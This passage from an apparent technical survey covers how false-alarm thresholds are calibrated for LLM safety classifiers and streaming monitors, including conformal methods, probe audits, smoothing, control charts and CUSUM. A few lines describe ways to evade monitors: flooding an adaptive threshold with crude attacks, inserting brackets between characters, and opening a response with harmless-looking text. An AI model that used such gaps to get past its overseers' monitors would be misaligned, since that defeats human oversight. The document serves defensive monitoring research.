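For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the minimum samples are:

| Maximum FPR | Harmless exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

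With only the minimum sample of 59 scores, the threshold is usually stricter than it needs to be. When it is set at the highest score, its true FPR averages 1/60, or 1.7%, against a budget of 5%. The classifier therefore misses some positives that it would catch at an FPR of 5%.

A larger sample allows a lower threshold. If the service uses the r-th highest score as its threshold, the true FPR exceeds the budget α only if fewer than r of the sampled exchanges come from the highest-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic. With a 5% budget and 100 harmless exchanges, the binomial probability of exceeding the budget is 3.7% for the second-highest score and 11.8% for the third-highest, so the second-highest is the lowest threshold that meets the 95% requirement. With a 0.1% budget and 10,000 exchanges, an ordinary threshold would flag ten of them, while one that meets the 95% requirement can flag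 at most four.

Gao uses this method, which comes from older statistical work on classifiers with limited false-positive rates. If the sample is too small for any threshold to qualify, Gao's procedure raises no alarms.

The guarantee requires the sampled cases to be independent and to come from the same population as future traffic. Fifty exchanges from one user aren't independent, so they don't count as fifty cases. The classifier also has to be final before the service scores the sample, because if engineers use the same cases to improve it, its false-positive rate will look too low. The guarantee covers the average over all harmless traffic, so the false-positive rate for one language or topic can still be much higher.

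### Online monitoring with conformal risk control

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies similar guarantees to a monitor that runs while a model is generating output. After each step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, a separate verifier model estimates how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

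A safe output causes a false alarm if any of its scores falls below the threshold. The researchers therefore count false alarms per output and set the threshold using only the lowest score of each safe output. This accounts for the many chances a long output has to trigger an alarm.

The first of their two methods, conformal risk control, limits the false-alarm rate on average. Given n safe outputs, it uses the most sensitive threshold for which:

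(false alarms among the n outputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

A new safe output is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the other n safe outputs. If the threshold flags k of those n, the new one is flagged only if it ranks among the k + 1 most suspicious, which has a probability of at most (k + 1)/(n + 1).

For a 0.1% budget, this method needs only 999 safe outputs, about a third of the 2,995 in the table above, but its guarantee is weaker. A threshold set at the most suspicious score among the 999 safe outputs has an average false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but any particular threshold set this way has a 37% chance of a higher true rate. That risk may matter more than the average to a service that sets its threshold once and keeps it for months.

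The second method calculates an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate at each threshold and uses the most sensitive threshold whose limit is within the budget. Like the order-statistics method, it controls the probability that the chosen threshold's false-alarm rate exceeds the budget.

Both methods assume that the outputs used to set the threshold are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Under this assumption, an output from last month's sample has the same distribution as one produced tomorrow.

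Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitors on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both methods kept false alarms within their budgets and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The researchers compared them with e-valuator, a more complicated system that learns how scores are distributed at each step. One version of e-valuator caught more wrong solutions when the budget was small, but for Mistral it exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets. The e-valuator monitors also raised alarms much later.

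On harmful conversations, the results depended mainly on the verifier. With a verifier fine-tuned to detect harm token by token, the monitors caught nearly all the unsafe responses in FineHarm, a collection of single-turn exchanges. With Llama Guard as the verifier, the detection rate stayed below 80% on multi-turn attacks collected by Anthropic. False alarms stayed within budget on both datasets.

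Using the chatbot's own confidence in each token, which takes less compute than the verifier, worked much worse. With a false-alarm budget of about 30%, token confidence caught around half of the wrong answers in Mistral's mathematics solutions, while the verifier caught more than 90%. The experiment tested budgets from 5% to 50%. Even 5% would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example, so success at these levels is weak evidence of performance at 0.1%.

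### Anthropic's thresholds on production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues report what happened when three systems with thresholds set on WildChat received production traffic. They also paid people to search for attacks that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions:

| System | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals in production | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
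| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Cascade of two guard models | 0.1% for the second model alone | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |

A service with a million exchanges a day might have expected 1,000 refusals from each system, but it would have got 730, 380 and 360. Because the shortfall differs between systems, the service can't correct the WildChat rate by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

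The comparison is imperfect, partly because the first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the attack tests, while the others protected Claude Opus 4. The cascade's refusal rate, which Cunningham and colleagues give as 0.036%, would probably have been below 0.1% even on WildChat, because the system refused an exchange only if its scores exceeded both models' thresholds. An earlier version of the first design, with different classifiers and settings, had refused 0.38% of production traffic.

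Users welcome fewer refusals than planned, but the shortfall also means that the false positive rate (FPR) is below the allowed limit. In the bell-curve illustration, an FPR of 0.036% corresponds to a detection rate of 84%, compared with 90% at 0.1%. If a service's operators accept an FPR of 0.1%, they can lower the threshold and catch more harm.

The production figures are flag rates, not FPRs, because they include correct refusals. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 90%, the cascade's 0.036% flag rate would imply an FPR of about 0.027%, and a quarter of its refusals would be correct. A fall in the flag rate could mean fewer false alarms, more misses or fewer attacks, and distinguishing between these requires labels.

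The flag rate limits the number of false alarms, so a service can set its threshold on its own recent, unlabelled traffic instead of a public dataset with different users. If the service in the running example flags the top 0.1%, at most 100 of its 1,000 flags can be correct, so the FPR is between 0.09% and 0.1%. However, the service shouldn't reset the threshold automatically every day to keep the flag rate constant. Attackers could then send thousands of crude attacks to fill the quota, which would raise the threshold and let subtler attacks through.

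### Gao's audit of activation probes

Gao tested whether activation probes with good AUROCs also made good alarms at fixed false-alarm budgets. The audit covered four tasks, with thresholds set by the order-statistics method at 95% confidence. These are the results for monitors that combined a probe with evidence from the visible text:

| Task | AUROC | Negative cases for setting the threshold | False alarms / detections, 5% budget | False alarms / detections, 10% budget |
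|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes conversations | 0.96 | 69 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Predicting that a model will refuse | 0.93 | 372 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Predicting that an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.80 | 100 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| Predicting that a web agent will fail | 0.87 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

On the first two tasks, the monitors stayed within their budgets but missed between 22% and 36% of the positive cases. The small sample partly explains the misses on high-stakes conversations. With 69 negative cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them, which gives an average FPR of only 1.4%. The refusal task had a much larger sample, and the main problem there at 5% was overlap between the scores of positive and negative cases.

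The third task used AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Gao had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each case ten times. The probes read the model's activations just after it received the planted instructions and before it acted on them. Gao counted alarms per case, so an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counted as a detection. A case with both kinds of attempt could count towards both rates.

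A probe that averaged activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. At the 5% setting, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. At the 10% setting, it detected four, with no false alarms. The AUROC is calculated over attempts and the detection rate over cases, so the two are not directly comparable, but the result shows that a high AUROC guarantees little about the few scores near a strict threshold.

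At the 5% setting, Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, raised no false alarms in 75 cases but caught only 2 of the 38. At the 10% setting, it caught 20 but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 (18.7%). The false alarm rate was 20.0% for both a monitor that used only the text and one that combined both kinds of evidence.

This overshoot is unlikely to be due to chance. Gao calculates that if the test cases had come from the same population as the cases used to set the threshold, 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a change. With one attempt per case instead of ten, the combined monitor raised false alarms in 4 of 34 cases at the 10% setting, which chance could easily explain, but Gao ran that analysis afterwards and warns against substituting it for the original result.

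The AgentDojo test also had fewer than the 40 positive cases that Gao had required in advance, so Gao labels it insufficiently supported. The shortage matters more for the detection rates than for the excess false alarms, which were measured on the 75 negative cases.

The rates also differed widely between settings. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor had an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. All of its correct detections came from those tasks too.

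On the web-agent task, Gao had only 23 negative cases, fewer than the 29 needed to set a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm budget. The monitor therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading because it would reflect the lack of data rather than the monitor's accuracy.

The classifier with the highest AUROC can be the wrong choice. In an exploratory test on the refusal task, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so this training method isn't a reliable fix.

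### Early warnings and drift

When an agent takes many steps, it matters when the first alarm is raised as well as whether one is raised. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict from the steps so far whether an agent's run would end in failure. They took the highest risk score from each successful run in a separate sample and used conformal prediction to set a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs.

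On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the measured false-alarm rate was slightly above target, between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on how far ahead the monitor had to predict. The researchers set each threshold on 718 successful runs and tested it on another 718. With samples of that size, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. All the τ²-Bench monitors shared the same two sets of runs, so their repeated overshoots aren't independent evidence. On WebArena, a test of web agents, the rates were between 7.2% and 9.1%.

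A detector can flag every failed run but do so too late to be useful. One of the simpler methods in the comparison, which looks for unusual patterns of activity, flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm. PrefixGuard's first alarms came with an average of 15% to 39% of the run left.

On τ²-Bench, earlier warnings came with more missed failures. The monitor caught 99.7% of failed runs with about 17% of the run remaining when it predicted failure within the next three steps, and 88% with 55% remaining when it predicted failure at any later point. On WebArena, the three-step monitor caught only 51% of failures, with an average lead of less than 4% of the run, even though its area under the precision-recall curve was higher than on τ²-Bench (0.84 compared with 0.70). Part of the difference in area comes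 from WebArena's larger share of positive examples, but whatever the cause, the area was a poor indicator of how useful the alarms would be.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, studied what happens when an agent's environment changes after the threshold has been set. Their system gives a risk score S to each step, such as finding a document, calling a tool or writing the answer, and combines them into a score for the whole run:

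run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − Sₙ)

Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give a run score of 0.43. The system accepts runs that score below a threshold and intervenes in the rest, for example by sending them to a person. The threshold is meant to limit accepted runs in which something went wrong to a target of 8% of all runs.

The researchers then made document retrieval less reliable. In one simulation that also made the tools less reliable, the share of bad accepted runs rose to 10.4% under a threshold based only on the final answer. The share reached 31.7% in an experiment built from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions. Thresholds based on the whole run kept the share at 1.3% in the simulation and close to zero in the SQuAD experiment, even without adjusting for drift. The main benefit came from scoring the steps where the failures occurred.

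To provide this protection in the SQuAD experiment, the whole-run methods intervened in about 68% of runs, compared with 45% for the threshold based on the final answer. Interrupting two-thirds of conversations would make a chatbot unusable.

The 8% target for the bad accepted share also means little when harm is rare. In the running example, a system that accepted everything would have a share of only 0.01%. To limit misses to 10 a day, the target would have to be 0.001%. Conformal risk control adds 1/(n + 1) to the measured rate, where n is the number of labelled exchanges, so the service would need at least 99,999 of them even if its threshold let through no harmful exchange in the sample.

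Opoku and Banahene also derive a guarantee for changing conditions by adding a margin to the target, based on how far current runs differ from those used to set the threshold. In their audit, the median margin after the shift was 67.5 percentage points, while the actual share of bad accepted runs was 0.3%. A margin that wide guarantees almost nothing, and the researchers present it as a warning signal rather than exact control. When the margin is large, they recommend intervening more often, sending cases to a person, or collecting new runs to reset the threshold.

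## How smoothing trades false alarms against misses

A classifier that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a service stops a response as soon as one token passes the threshold, a single error anywhere flags the whole exchange. Suppose that each token of a harmless exchange passes the threshold with probability p, and that these errors are independent. All n tokens stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)^n, so the rate for the whole exchange is:

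FPR per exchange = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao works out that a 5% error rate becomes 40% over 10 independent looks and 64% over 20.

If the errors aren't independent, the FPR per exchange can be anywhere between p and np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). It equals p when all the errors fall in the same few exchanges, and np when no exchange contains more than one. For 10 looks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%, so a per-token error rate is a poor guide to how many exchanges a service will interrupt. *SentGuard*, which checks a response after each sentence, therefore also reports a streaming false positive rate, which counts the whole response as a false positive if it gets even one wrong flag.

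Longer exchanges also trigger more false alarms. To flag only 0.1% of harmless 500-token exchanges, a service needs a per-token error rate of about 2 in a million. If errors are independent, the same threshold would flag 1% of harmless exchanges with 5,000 tokens and 9.5% of those with 50,000. The long harmless prompts that Kramár and colleagues tested averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length the threshold would flag about 83%.

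Smoothing lowers the error rate at each position by averaging out isolated high scores. It does the same to short bursts of real harm.

### The two averages and how much noise they remove

The sliding-window mean is the plain average of the last M logits:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The exponential moving average (EMA) mixes the newest logit with the previous average:

e_t = a × z_t + (1 − a) × e_(t−1)

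Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a 16-token sliding window but used an exponential moving average (EMA) when running it. A sliding window of M tokens requires storing the last M scores, while an EMA requires storing only one number.

Writing out the EMA shows how quickly old scores fade:

e_t = a z_t + a(1 − a) z_(t−1) + a(1 − a)² z_(t−2) + … + (1 − a)^t e_0

If the scores are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of any weighted sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For the window, that sum is M × (1/M)² = 1/M. For the EMA, once the starting value has faded, it is:

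a² × [1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …] = a² / [1 − (1 − a)²] = a / (2 − a)

The two averages remove the same amount of noise when 1/M = a/(2 − a), which gives a = 2/(M + 1). SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the same rule. An EMA with a = 0.5 is as noisy as a 3-token window, and one with a = 0.1 is as noisy as a 19-token window. An EMA needs a = 0.118 to match a 16-token window.

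Two averages with equal noise can still respond differently to a spike. If one token scores 10 above its neighbours, a 4-token mean rises by 2.5 and stays there for four tokens. The matching EMA, with a = 0.4, rises by 4 and then decays to 2.4, 1.4 and 0.9 above its old level. The EMA responds more strongly to short events, harmful or not, because it gives the newest token a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

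All of this assumes that neighbouring scores are independent, which is unlikely because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence and share most of their context. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ, and falls to ρ² two tokens apart, ρ³ three apart and so on, the variance of the mean becomes:

(σ²/M) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/M) ρ^k], summed over k from 1 to M − 1

For M = 16 and ρ = 0.9, the square bracket comes to 9.8, so the variance is 0.61σ² and the standard deviation is 0.78σ. Averaging over 16 tokens therefore cuts the standard deviation by only 22%, compared with 75% for independent scores. The matching EMA cuts it by 26%. To predict what smoothing will achieve, an engineer needs to measure the correlation on real exchanges.

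### A worked example

Suppose the logits of harmless text follow a bell curve with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, the scores are independent, and every exchange has 500 tokens. The limit on false alarms is 0.1% of harmless exchanges, or about 1,000 a day in the running example.

Without smoothing, each token is allowed a 2 in a million chance of passing the threshold. In a normal distribution, a value has that chance of being more than 4.61 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is therefore −4 + 4.61 × 2 = 5.22.

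A 16-token mean has a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5. The exchange has 485 complete windows, and the np bound holds even though the windows aren't independent, because they overlap. The service stays within its budget if each window exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 0.001/485, which puts the threshold 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, at −4 + 4.6 × 0.5 = −1.70.

Suppose an exchange contains a 40-token harmful passage whose logits average +1, with the same standard deviation of 2. Without smoothing, each of its tokens has a 1.7% chance of exceeding the threshold of 5.22, so the service catches the passage with probability 1 − 0.983^40, or about 50%. With smoothing, any window wholly inside the passage has an expected average of +1, which is 5.4 standard deviations of the window average above the threshold of −1.70, so the service almost always catches the passage.

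The result reverses for a 2-token passage with a mean of +6. Without smoothing, each token passes 5.22 about 65% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. A 16-token window that contains both harmful tokens also contains 14 harmless ones, so its average is:

(2 × 6 + 14 × (−4)) / 16 = −2.75

The expected window average is 2.1 standard deviations below the threshold, so noise lifts the average above the threshold only 1.8% of the time. Fifteen windows contain both tokens, so the chance of catching the passage is at most about 27%. The true chance is lower because those windows share most of their tokens.

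The same calculation for other window lengths, with a third passage that is long but faint, gives:

| Tokens averaged | Threshold | 40 tokens at +1 | 2 tokens at +6 | 200 tokens at −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 5.22 | 50% | 88% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.61 | over 99% | at least 65% | under 20% |
| 16 | −1.70 | over 99% | at most 27% | at least 49% |
| 64 | −2.85 | over 99% | at most 3% | over 99% |

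In every row, the false alarm rate is at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Long averaging windows catch faint, drawn-out harm but miss short bursts. Averaging over four tokens is enough to catch the 40-token passage, and a longer window only makes the service worse at catching bursts.

An exponential moving average (EMA) with a = 0.118 has the same noise as the 16-token mean, and almost the same threshold if the EMA starts at −4. But the two newest tokens get 22% of the weight instead of 12.5%, so the EMA catches the 2-token burst at least 43% of the time.

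The comparison is fair only because each row has its own threshold. If an engineer adds a 16-token mean but leaves the threshold at 5.22, false alarms practically disappear, because 5.22 is then 18 standard deviations above the harmless average. Detection practically disappears too, because even a window full of tokens from the 40-token passage averages +1, more than 8 standard deviations below the threshold. Someone who looked only at the false alarms would think smoothing had worked perfectly. If the engineer instead turns smoothing off but keeps the threshold of −1.70, the classifier flags essentially every exchange, because 12% of harmless tokens score above that level.

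Correlation between token scores reduces the gains from smoothing. With ρ = 0.9, the 16-token mean has a standard deviation of 1.57, and the np bound puts its threshold at 3.2. The mean of a window entirely inside the 40-token passage then exceeds that threshold only 8% of the time. A single unsmoothed token from the passage exceeds its own threshold 1.7% of the time, so smoothing still helps, but detection is no longer nearly certain.

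The bell curve also overstates the unsmoothed rule's performance, because it contains almost no extreme scores. Cunningham and colleagues introduced smoothing because one token with a spuriously high activation could otherwise flag a whole exchange. Suppose that 1 in 100 harmless exchanges contains one stray token with a mean logit of +8. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the unsmoothed threshold has to rise from 5.22 to about 10.6. The service then catches only 2% of the 2-token bursts and practically none of the 40-token passages. The stray token raises the 16-token mean to only −3.25 on average in the windows that contain it, well below the smoothed threshold of −1.70, and adds at most 0.015 percentage points to the FPR. With such spikes in the traffic, smoothing can therefore be better even at catching short bursts.

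Scoring less often is another way to reduce the number of looks. *PGuard* has an option to report a score only once every few tokens, on the grounds that risk usually shows across phrases or passages and not in isolated tokens. If the service looked at the raw score of every 16th token, it would have about 31 looks per exchange, and the threshold could fall from 5.22 to 4.0. But it would look at only two or three tokens of the 40-token passage and catch it about 16% of the time, compared with 50% when it scores every token. Looking less often saves computation without replacing an average. (In the versions of *PGuard* that carry information forward from token to token, the model still updates that information at every step, so less is lost.)

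### How long the alarm takes

A smoothed score needs time to rise. Suppose that the mean logit jumps from μ₀ to μ₁ when a harmful passage begins. After k harmful tokens, the expected averages are:

- sliding-window mean: μ₀ + (k/M)(μ₁ − μ₀), for k up to M
- EMA: μ₀ + [1 − (1 − a)^k](μ₁ − μ₀)

For a threshold h, let f = (h − μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀). This is the fraction of the jump that the average has to cover before the alarm. Solving for k gives the delay:

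- sliding-window mean: k = f × M
- EMA: k = log(1 − f) / log(1 − a)

In the worked example, the score jumps by 5, from −4 to +1, and the threshold of −1.70 is 2.3 above the starting level, so f is 2.3/5, or 0.46. The 16-token window takes 7.4 tokens to reach the threshold, so the alarm comes at the eighth. The matching EMA takes 5 tokens because it gives more weight to recent scores. A 64-token window takes 15. If f is greater than 1, the average settles below the threshold, and only noise can cause an alarm. These formulas follow the expected path, so the alarm may come somewhat earlier or later in any one exchange.

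Smoothing doesn't always add delay. Without it, each token of this passage has a 1.7% chance of raising the alarm, so the average wait in a long enough passage would be 58 tokens. But smoothing does delay the alarm when the harm is blatant. If the passage had a mean of +10, the unsmoothed rule would almost always stop it at the first token, while the 16-token mean would take three tokens.

If the user sees each token as the model writes it, an eight-token delay in the alarm reveals a fifth of the 40-token passage. Those tokens may be an empty opening phrase or the name of the one ingredient the user was looking for. The service can hold back the newest eight tokens until the average has caught up. At 50 tokens a second, this delays all text by 0.16 seconds for every user. A 64-token window would need a buffer nearly twice as long, and noise can delay the alarm beyond any fixed buffer.

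*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) argues that the number of tokens output before the alarm determines whether a detector of made-up statements is useful. Researchers mostly report the AUROC over all tokens, which doesn't measure this delay.

Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, did measure the delay for three checkers on responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream is the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard, SingProbe is a probe, and ToRA is the researchers' own system, which adds a small trained adapter to the guarded model. The thresholds allowed false alarms on at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 safe responses:

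| Checker | Caught, 5% budget | Median delay | Caught, 1% budget | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

ToRA doesn't average scores. It raises an alarm at the first token whose score reaches the threshold, so its delay comes from how strict the threshold is. Lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% made every checker slower and less sensitive, and a service that allows only 0.1% would probably see even longer delays. The median delay also doesn't show how late the slower half of the alarms came, and those alarms let the most text through.

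### Where the average starts

An EMA needs a starting value e_0, which has a weight of (1 − a)^t after t tokens. With a = 0.5, the weight is below 0.1% after ten tokens. With a = 0.118, it is still 29% after ten tokens and takes 37 tokens to fall below 1%.

The EMA probe that Kramár and colleagues tested starts at 0 and uses a = 0.5. In the worked example, starting the slower EMA at 0 would make the service flag every harmless exchange at the first token, because the first average would be around −0.5, which is above the threshold of −1.69. With a threshold above 0, starting at 0 makes the alarm less sensitive. If a = 0.5, the first token's logit has to be at least twice the threshold to raise an alarm at once.

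If smoothing starts from the first token's own score, the initial value is unaveraged. Its standard deviation is 2 instead of 0.5, and 12% of harmless exchanges would begin above −1.69. A sliding window has the same problem if the software averages whatever tokens are available until the window fills. Cunningham and colleagues' formula avoids this by starting at token M, except for training examples shorter than M tokens, where they average the available tokens and make a single prediction.

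The safest choice is the typical score of harmless text, which is −4 in the example. The average is then less noisy than usual at first, because its variance is:

σ² × [a / (2 − a)] × [1 − (1 − a)^(2t)]

SAS uses this formula to set tighter limits at the start. In the worked example, the threshold for the first token could be −2.9 instead of −1.69, and would then rise as more tokens came in. A constant threshold is simpler but reacts slowly to harm that begins with the first word.

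In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (1990), the statisticians Lucas and Saccucci studied a more aggressive option for factories, a "head start" that places e_0 halfway between the normal level and the limit. With a = 0.1, it cut the average time to detect a moderate fault present from the start from 10.3 readings to 6.9, while the average time to a false alarm fell only from 500 readings to 468. Their reason for using a head start was that machines are most likely to be off target just after a restart. Using one in a safety classifier would need a similar reason, such as evidence that harmful responses usually turn harmful in their opening words.

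### Requiring several flags in a row

Some systems ignore a high score unless the next one is also high. Zibakhsh and colleagues used this kind of rule for Qwen3Guard-Stream when they compared accuracy on complete responses, flagging a response only if the model classified two consecutive tokens as unsafe.

If scores are independent and each passes the threshold by chance with probability p, two given neighbours both pass with probability p². A 500-token exchange has 499 neighbouring pairs, so a false-alarm budget of 0.1% allows p² = 0.001/499, or p = 0.14%. In the worked example, that lowers the threshold from 5.22 to 1.97. The service then catches 96% of both the 40-token passages and the 2-token bursts, more than the unsmoothed rule catches of either. It catches only about 3% of the faint 200-token passages, because two high scores rarely occur next to each other there. It would also miss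 nearly every single-token burst.

The p² formula fails badly when neighbouring scores are correlated. With ρ = 0.9, a harmless token would score above 1.97 nearly half the time when the previous token did, instead of 0.14% of the time. The second flag would add little evidence, and the service would far exceed its false-alarm budget. The service can still use the rule if it sets the threshold by running the complete rule on real harmless exchanges.

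A single low score also resets the count of consecutive high scores. In one kind of attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the user tells the model to put a pair of brackets between every two characters of its answer. If the brackets received low scores, a long harmful answer might never produce two high scores in a row. The low scores would also bring down an average, but they wouldn't reset it to zero.

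### Control charts

Factory engineers faced the same trade-off decades earlier, when they monitored measurements to detect quickly that a machine had gone out of adjustment. Walter Shewhart's 1924 control chart raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits, as an unsmoothed threshold does. In 1959, S. W. Roberts introduced a chart based on the EMA, which he called the geometric moving average chart.

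Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the number of readings before an alarm. It should be long while the machine works properly and short after a fault. Lucas and Saccucci computed it for many values of a, with limits that give one false alarm per 500 readings on average. These are some of their results for different sizes of fault:

| Shift in the mean | No averaging | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.03 |
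|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 201 | 88.8 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Heavy averaging detects the smallest shift about seven times faster but takes more than twice as long to detect the largest. The best value of a therefore depends on which fault the engineer most wants to catch, and also on the acceptable false-alarm rate. For a shift of 2 standard deviations, the best value falls from about 0.5 with one false alarm per 100 readings to between 0.26 and 0.29 with one per 5,000, which is equivalent to lengthening the window from 3 tokens to about 6.

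These charts are designed for false alarm rates far higher than would be acceptable in a chatbot. An average of one false alarm per 500 tokens would interrupt about 63% of harmless 500-token exchanges. Limiting interruptions to 0.1% of these exchanges would require an average run length of about 500,000 tokens, a hundred times the highest value that Lucas and Saccucci considered. Their results are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the trade-offs than for choosing a safety classifier's settings.

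One of their improvements, the combined chart, carries over directly. It raises an alarm if the average passes its limit or a single reading passes a much higher one. In the worked example, the service could split its 0.1% budget equally between a 16-token mean, with a threshold of −1.63, and single tokens, with a threshold of 5.51. It would still catch nearly all the 40-token passages, and it would catch at least 84% of the 2-token bursts, compared with at most 27% for the mean alone.

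Lucas and Saccucci advise against the combined chart where stray readings are common, because a single one can trigger an alarm. They suggest instead leaving any lone extreme reading out of the average and treating two in a row as an alarm. The better version for a safety classifier depends on whether its isolated high scores are mostly glitches or mostly short pieces of harmful text. An operator can check this by labelling a sample of the text that received those scores.

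### Cumulative sums

E. S. Page proposed a different approach in 1954. Instead of averaging the scores, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each one lies above a reference value r, and never lets the total fall below zero:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + z_t − r)

The system raises an alarm when G_t reaches a threshold h. With r = −1.5, for example, the logits −4, −3, 2, 1, 0 and 3 give values of G_t of 0, 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 12. Because G_t cannot fall below zero, a long harmless opening does not offset later harm.

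An EMA can be slower to detect a shift if earlier readings pushed it in the opposite direction, an effect Lucas and Saccucci call inertia. In their worst case, the EMA was near the opposite limit when the fault began, and it took 4.2 readings to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 normally. A user who could make a response start with unusually harmless-looking text might delay detection by a few tokens in the same way.

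The usual reference value is halfway between the harmless mean and the harmful one, which is −1.5 for the 40-token passage in the worked example. For independent scores that follow bell curves with the same variance, the chance of a false alarm within n tokens is at most:

n × e^(−h(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²)

Setting this to 0.001 for 500 tokens gives h = 10.5. The total grows by 2.5 per token during the 40-token passage, so the alarm comes after about five tokens, and the service almost never misses the passage. The 2-token burst adds 15 on average and triggers the alarm at least 94% of the time. The CUSUM does better than the 16-token mean on both passages. The faint passage, at −2.5, is below the reference value, so the total tends to shrink during it. Catching it reliably would take a second CUSUM with a lower reference value.

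The advantage is this large partly because the window is too long for these passages. Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between CUSUMs and EMAs designed for the same size of fault.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies a CUSUM to whole conversations, adding up the log-odds of harm from turn to turn to catch attacks that escalate gradually. It cites a 1986 proof that the CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. But *SafeDream* sets the reference value at the average score of harmless conversations, rather than halfway between that and the average for harmful ones. In harmless text the total then doesn't tend to fall, and because it can't go below zero, noise slowly pushes it up. With the logits of the worked example, it would average about 35 after 500 harmless tokens, more than three times the threshold of 10.5. Over a few turns the drift is much smaller.

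*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs a CUSUM over the tokens of a prompt to find machine-generated jailbreak text. Its score is the language model's uncertainty about each next token, rescaled so that 0 is the normal level, and its main tests use 0 as the reference value. Lowering the reference to −0.5 improved F1 on all six models tested, but the CUSUM total then climbs by half a point per token even in ordinary text, so a harmless prompt will raise an alarm if it is long enough. The method also estimates where the jailbreak text begins by going back to the last point where the total was zero, a marker that a moving average lacks.

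The 1986 result holds only if the model of the scores is right both before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* shows that a wrong model can delay detection. A CUSUM that assumed independent normal distributions for 33 features took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, far longer than the theoretical minimum.

All standard control charts also assume independent readings. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* notes that correlated readings cause extra false alarms on charts designed for independent ones. For token scores, an operator can set the threshold using the highest smoothed score or total in each harmless exchange instead of the textbook formula, much as Schirmer and colleagues did with the most suspicious score of each safe output.

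## Measured effects of smoothing in safety probes

In published tests, probes that average over roughly 10 to 20 tokens have usually done better than probes with no averaging. They have also done better than most probes that average over the whole text when prompts are very long, but they can do worse on short conversations. Many of these experiments changed the training as well as the averaging, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from smoothing.

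### Averaging over a few tokens or over everything

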